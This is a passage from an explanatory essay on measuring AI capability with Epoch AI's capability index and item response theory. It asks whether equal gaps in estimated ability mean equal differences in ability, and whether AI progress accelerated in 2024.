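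The index's results are closer to projection, which predicts performance on one test from performance on others for similar test takers. By that standard the index does fairly well. In the paper that introduced it, a model's capability and a benchmark's parameters explained on average 71% of the variance in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These scores were also used in the fit, so predictions of new scores would probably be less accurate.

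Ho and colleagues tested their capability index on outside data, the time horizons measured by METR. They used 60% of the models METR had measured to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the time horizons of the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. As with the general factor, much of this success probably comes from distinguishing old models from new ones.

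The index also has limits similar to those of the links between tests that the National Research Council studied, which worked better for state averages than for individual pupils. The index's overall trend holds when benchmarks are removed, but the order of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 depends on how much of the test is mathematics.

More testing could strengthen the links between benchmarks. The most useful models to test would be those of intermediate ability, from several developers, on pairs of benchmarks where they score well away from 0% and 100%. Running the newest models on GSM8K would add little because nearly all would score close to 100%, as would running models from 2023 on FrontierMath, where they would score close to zero.

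## Does an equal gap in estimated ability mean an equal difference in ability?

Epoch's index gives each AI model a number, and people draw lines through the numbers to judge how fast AI is improving. Suppose three successive models score 130, 140 and 155. If higher numbers mean more ability, each model is more able than the one before. But we can say that the second gain in ability was 50% larger than the first only if one point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. The same condition applies to saying that progress has sped up, because that also compares the sizes of two gains.

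A scale is *ordinal* if only the order of its numbers has meaning, and *interval* if equal gaps also represent equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the two by which transformations preserve the scale's meaning: any that keep the order for an ordinal scale, but only changes of zero point and unit for an interval scale. The paper gives a capability score from an item response model as an example of an interval scale for AI, but researchers dispute whether such scores qualify.

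### Stretching the scale

Take the Rasch model and replace each ability θ by φ = exp(θ) and each difficulty b by d = exp(b). The formula becomes

P = φ / (φ + d)

and every test taker has the same chance on every item as before. Now suppose that a developer's best system gains one logit a year:

| Year | θ | exp(θ) | Percentage correct on items of difficulty 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
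| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 4 | 3 | 20.1 | 95% |

Progress is steady on θ, speeds up on exp(θ) and slows down in percentages. All three columns put the systems in the same order and fit their answers equally well, so testing cannot show which column is the true scale of ability.

The same works for any strictly increasing function g. If φ = g(θ), the two-parameter model becomes

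P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(g⁻¹(φ) − b)))

which gives the old probabilities from the new numbers. The link between two calibrations was a straight line only because both calibrations used logistic curves. If the curves can change shape, the answers fix only the order of the test takers, and the choice of the logistic curve fixes the spacing.

Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, made use of this freedom. In all six data sets available, harder items tended to have higher discriminations, and a suitable transformation of the ability scale removed the pattern. For example, suppose that a = exp(0.3b). On the scale

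θ\* = (exp(0.3θ) − 1) / 0.3

every item is equally steep at its own difficulty. But abilities of 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 1.17 and 2.74, so the second gap is now about a third larger than the first.

### The Rasch school's case for equal units

On a Rasch scale, one more logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.72 on every item, for weak and strong test takers alike. In that sense, a logit is the same amount everywhere. This no longer holds when items differ in discrimination, because the multiplier then varies from item to item.

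*The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) sets out a deeper argument from the Rasch school. We know that weight has equal units because two lumps of clay joined together weigh the sum of the two. Nobody can join two people's abilities in this way, but in 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey's theory of *additive conjoint measurement* showed that orderings alone can yield equal units when two factors jointly produce a result. In the Rasch model, the factors are ability and difficulty, and the result is the chance of success.

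Suppose a weak system is exactly as likely to solve an easy item as a somewhat stronger system is to solve a hard one. The gap in ability between the systems then offsets the gap in difficulty between the items. If the same is true of two far more capable systems on these items, the gap in ability between them must equal the gap between the first two. This comparison doesn't assume a logistic curve.

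This works only if such comparisons are consistent with each other. One requirement is that all test takers find the items in the same order of difficulty. Another is *double cancellation*. Suppose system 1 does at least as well on item 2 as system 2 does on item 1, and system 2 does at least as well on item 3 as system 3 does on item 2. If only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, then

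θ₁ − b₂ ≥ θ₂ − b₁

θ₂ − b₃ ≥ θ₃ − b₂

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling θ₂ and b₂ gives θ₁ − b₃ ≥ θ₃ − b₁. System 1 must therefore do at least as well on item 3 as system 3 does on item 1. If it does worse, no choice of numbers for the systems and items can make the data additive.

Davison, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidimensional Model to Facilitate Within Person Comparison of Attributes*, list two further axioms, one ruling out infinite gaps and the other requiring that a suitable ability or difficulty always exists to balance a comparison. They also report Hubert Brogden's 1977 result that the probabilities in the Rasch model satisfy the axioms, while those in the two- and three-parameter models do not. Items with crossing curves already fail the first requirement.

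The axioms guarantee a scale on which ability and difficulty combine by subtraction, but choosing that scale is still a convention, because φ / (φ + d) describes the same data with division. On the division scale, equal ratios of ability, rather than equal gaps, have equal effects on the odds of success. The Rasch school's argument therefore gives "equal difference" a clear meaning, an equal change in the log-odds of success on these items, but does not show that ability itself has such units.

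### What the critics answer

The psychologist Joel Michell argued that psychometricians assume abilities are quantities without testing the assumption, and hide that they haven't tested it. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) replied that his arguments are largely irrelevant to item response models, which use probabilities to deal with measurement error. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models.

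A good fit is a weak test, even though it seems to be the one Michell asks for. Perline and colleagues analysed the records of 490 released convicts on nine yes-or-no items, such as employment and drug history. A program searched for the transformation that made the data most nearly additive, without assuming a logistic curve, and its estimates for the people correlated at 0.997 with the Rasch estimates. This correlation gives little support for the logistic spacing, because there were only eight score groups, and almost any two increasing sequences of eight numbers that bend only gently will correlate highly. With nine equally difficult items, for example, the Rasch estimates for scores of 1 to 8 would correlate at 0.995 with the raw scores. In a more specific check, six of the nine items did not keep the same difficulty across score groups.

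Direct tests of the axioms on other data have also been inconclusive. Davison and colleagues report that the data passed some of the many comparisons and failed others. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) defends the model. It acknowledges that fitting the model does not automatically produce a conjoint measurement scale, but argues that it could in principle.

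Michell has another objection, known as the Rasch paradox. A system of ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving an item of difficulty 0 and an 88% chance of solving one of difficulty −1, and we can infer from the difference how far apart the items are. If its answers contained almost no randomness, the system would nearly always solve both, and we would learn only that both are below its ability. Removing the error would remove the information about spacing, which is strange for a measuring instrument. Michell (2014) maintains in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* that the paradox is genuine. One possible reply is that the randomness is part of the ability. If being good at something partly means succeeding more often, the chance of success is what we want to measure, and its gradual rise is informative.

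For AI benchmarks, the Rasch defence is mostly unavailable anyway, since their discriminations often differ widely.

### Two curves that fit the same benchmarks

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. How much of this spacing comes from the data?

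Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve behind the index with a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. The two fitted almost equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the clipped line. But the choice between them can change which of two gaps in estimated ability is larger. Suppose three models score 50%, 75% and 95% on one benchmark. A logistic curve with a slope of 1 puts their abilities at 0, 1.10 and 2.94, so the second gap is larger than the first. A clipped line as steep as that curve is at 50% puts them at 0, 1.0 and 1.8, which makes the second gap smaller.

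Across many overlapping benchmarks, much of this difference should average out, since a model near the top of one benchmark is in the middle of another. The physician and researcher Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, also considers the choice between common curves relatively minor. Lewis points out that models' index scores correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks, so discarding the spacing hardly changes the overall picture. Such a high correlation is less reassuring for claims about acceleration, because a line whose slope doubles halfway along still correlates at 0.99 with a straight one.

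Lewis is more worried about the assumption that the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. It would be surprising if scores on chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks all rose with general capability in exactly the same way. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, as in Mokken scaling, the data would again determine only the order of the models.

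A comparison of three OpenAI models shows how the relative size of two improvements can depend on the spacing of the scores. In a version of the index that includes older data, an early GPT-3 model scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.6 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse early data made the estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the intervals are essentially products of the statistical model's assumptions. Taking logarithms of the three scores keeps their order but makes the two steps almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.48.

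### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues looked for accelerations by fitting two joined straight lines to the scores of the leading models. The slope rose from 0.352 units per year before April 2024 to 0.689 afterwards, a factor of 1.95, which is just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. They also ran the search on simulated data without any acceleration. It wrongly detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. They therefore recommend using the search only to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence.

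Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* later reported a similar change, from about 8 index points per year before April 2024 to about 15 after. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. Agreement between the two measures makes a chance result less likely, but both could be distorted in the same way.

Lewis suggests that new benchmarks may have tilted the index towards the strengths of reasoning models. Many benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as models trained to reason at length, and adding them would have had this effect if those models were especially strong on such tasks. METR's suite similarly combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and progress appears to speed up near the point where the short actions give way to the longer tasks. Lewis also found that benchmarks from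 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, but accepts that the evidence is far from conclusive. The index already allows discrimination to vary between benchmarks, so the higher values could reflect a real difference in the newer ones.

The same pattern could even make the acceleration look larger. Lord's remedy for harder items with higher discriminations was to stretch the upper part of the scale until the slopes matched. If the newest models fall where the benchmarks are 1.5 times as steep, their 15 points a year would become about 22 on the stretched scale, nearly three times the earlier pace. There is therefore good evidence that the leading models kept improving after April 2024, but it is much less certain that they improved twice as fast.

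### "No good y-axis"

Lewis argues that none of the current measures has equal units of AI capability. At the index's launch, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation held, a gain of 15 points a year would multiply the time horizon by eight each year, for example from 1 hour to 8 and then to 64. Plotted over time, the same models would follow a straight line on the index but a steep upward curve in hours.

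It would be odd to read the hours as capability, because the 426-minute gain in time horizon from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would then be a greater advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that time horizons grow exponentially partly because the time people need for a task seems to multiply as the task gets harder. But an intuition that hours exaggerate recent progress does not establish that index points measure it correctly.

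Even if a benchmark measured success in perfectly equal units, equal gaps in score might not mean equal gaps in the broader ability. Equal gaps on a Rasch scale built from mathematics questions represent equal changes in the odds of answering such questions correctly, but "ability at mathematics" might include finding new proofs or choosing good problems. A small rise in the score could accompany a large change in those abilities, or the reverse. Lewis compares this with football, where running speed helps players and can be measured exactly, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

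### Giving a gap a practical meaning

Predicted success on particular tasks does not change when we stretch the scale, so a gap is easiest to interpret in those terms. Systems A and B from the worked comparison are 0.82 logits apart. Under the Rasch model, B's odds of success are 2.3 times A's on every task, but the practical difference depends on how hard the task is:

| Difficulty of the task | System A | System B |
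|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| −0.39 | 80% | 90% |
| 1.41 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 4.0% |

On the easiest tasks, A fails 67 times in 10,000 and B fails 30 times. That could be the most important difference in the table if each failure is a crash. On the hardest tasks, both usually fail, but B's 4% success rate could be very useful if someone can check the answers easily and needs only one success. These predictions depend on how well the model fits the tasks, so they are most reliable for tasks similar to those used in the calibration.

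We can also compare systems by date, which doesn't require equal units. If one developer's model reaches the level that a rival's model reached eight months earlier, the lag is eight months whether we measure ability by θ, exp(θ) or any other scale that keeps the order. We can also check whether the lag is growing. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) recommends tracking specific milestones and putting sample outputs side by side. Lewis favours economic measures such as revenue or willingness to pay. Their units matter to people, but these measures also depend on prices, products and how quickly users adapt.

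*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) instead bases its unit on the items themselves. Each item asks a system to continue a sequence, and its difficulty in bits depends on how much information a small language model needs to specify the pattern and how long the pattern takes to carry out. One more bit doubles the estimated work of finding the pattern by search, whoever takes the test. For twelve AI models, this difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success on the items. Unlike logits, bits have a meaning that doesn't depend on the test takers' answers, and the scale has a true zero. But the number of bits depends on which language model is used to calculate it, and each doubling of search work is an equal step in ability only if we define ability by search work.
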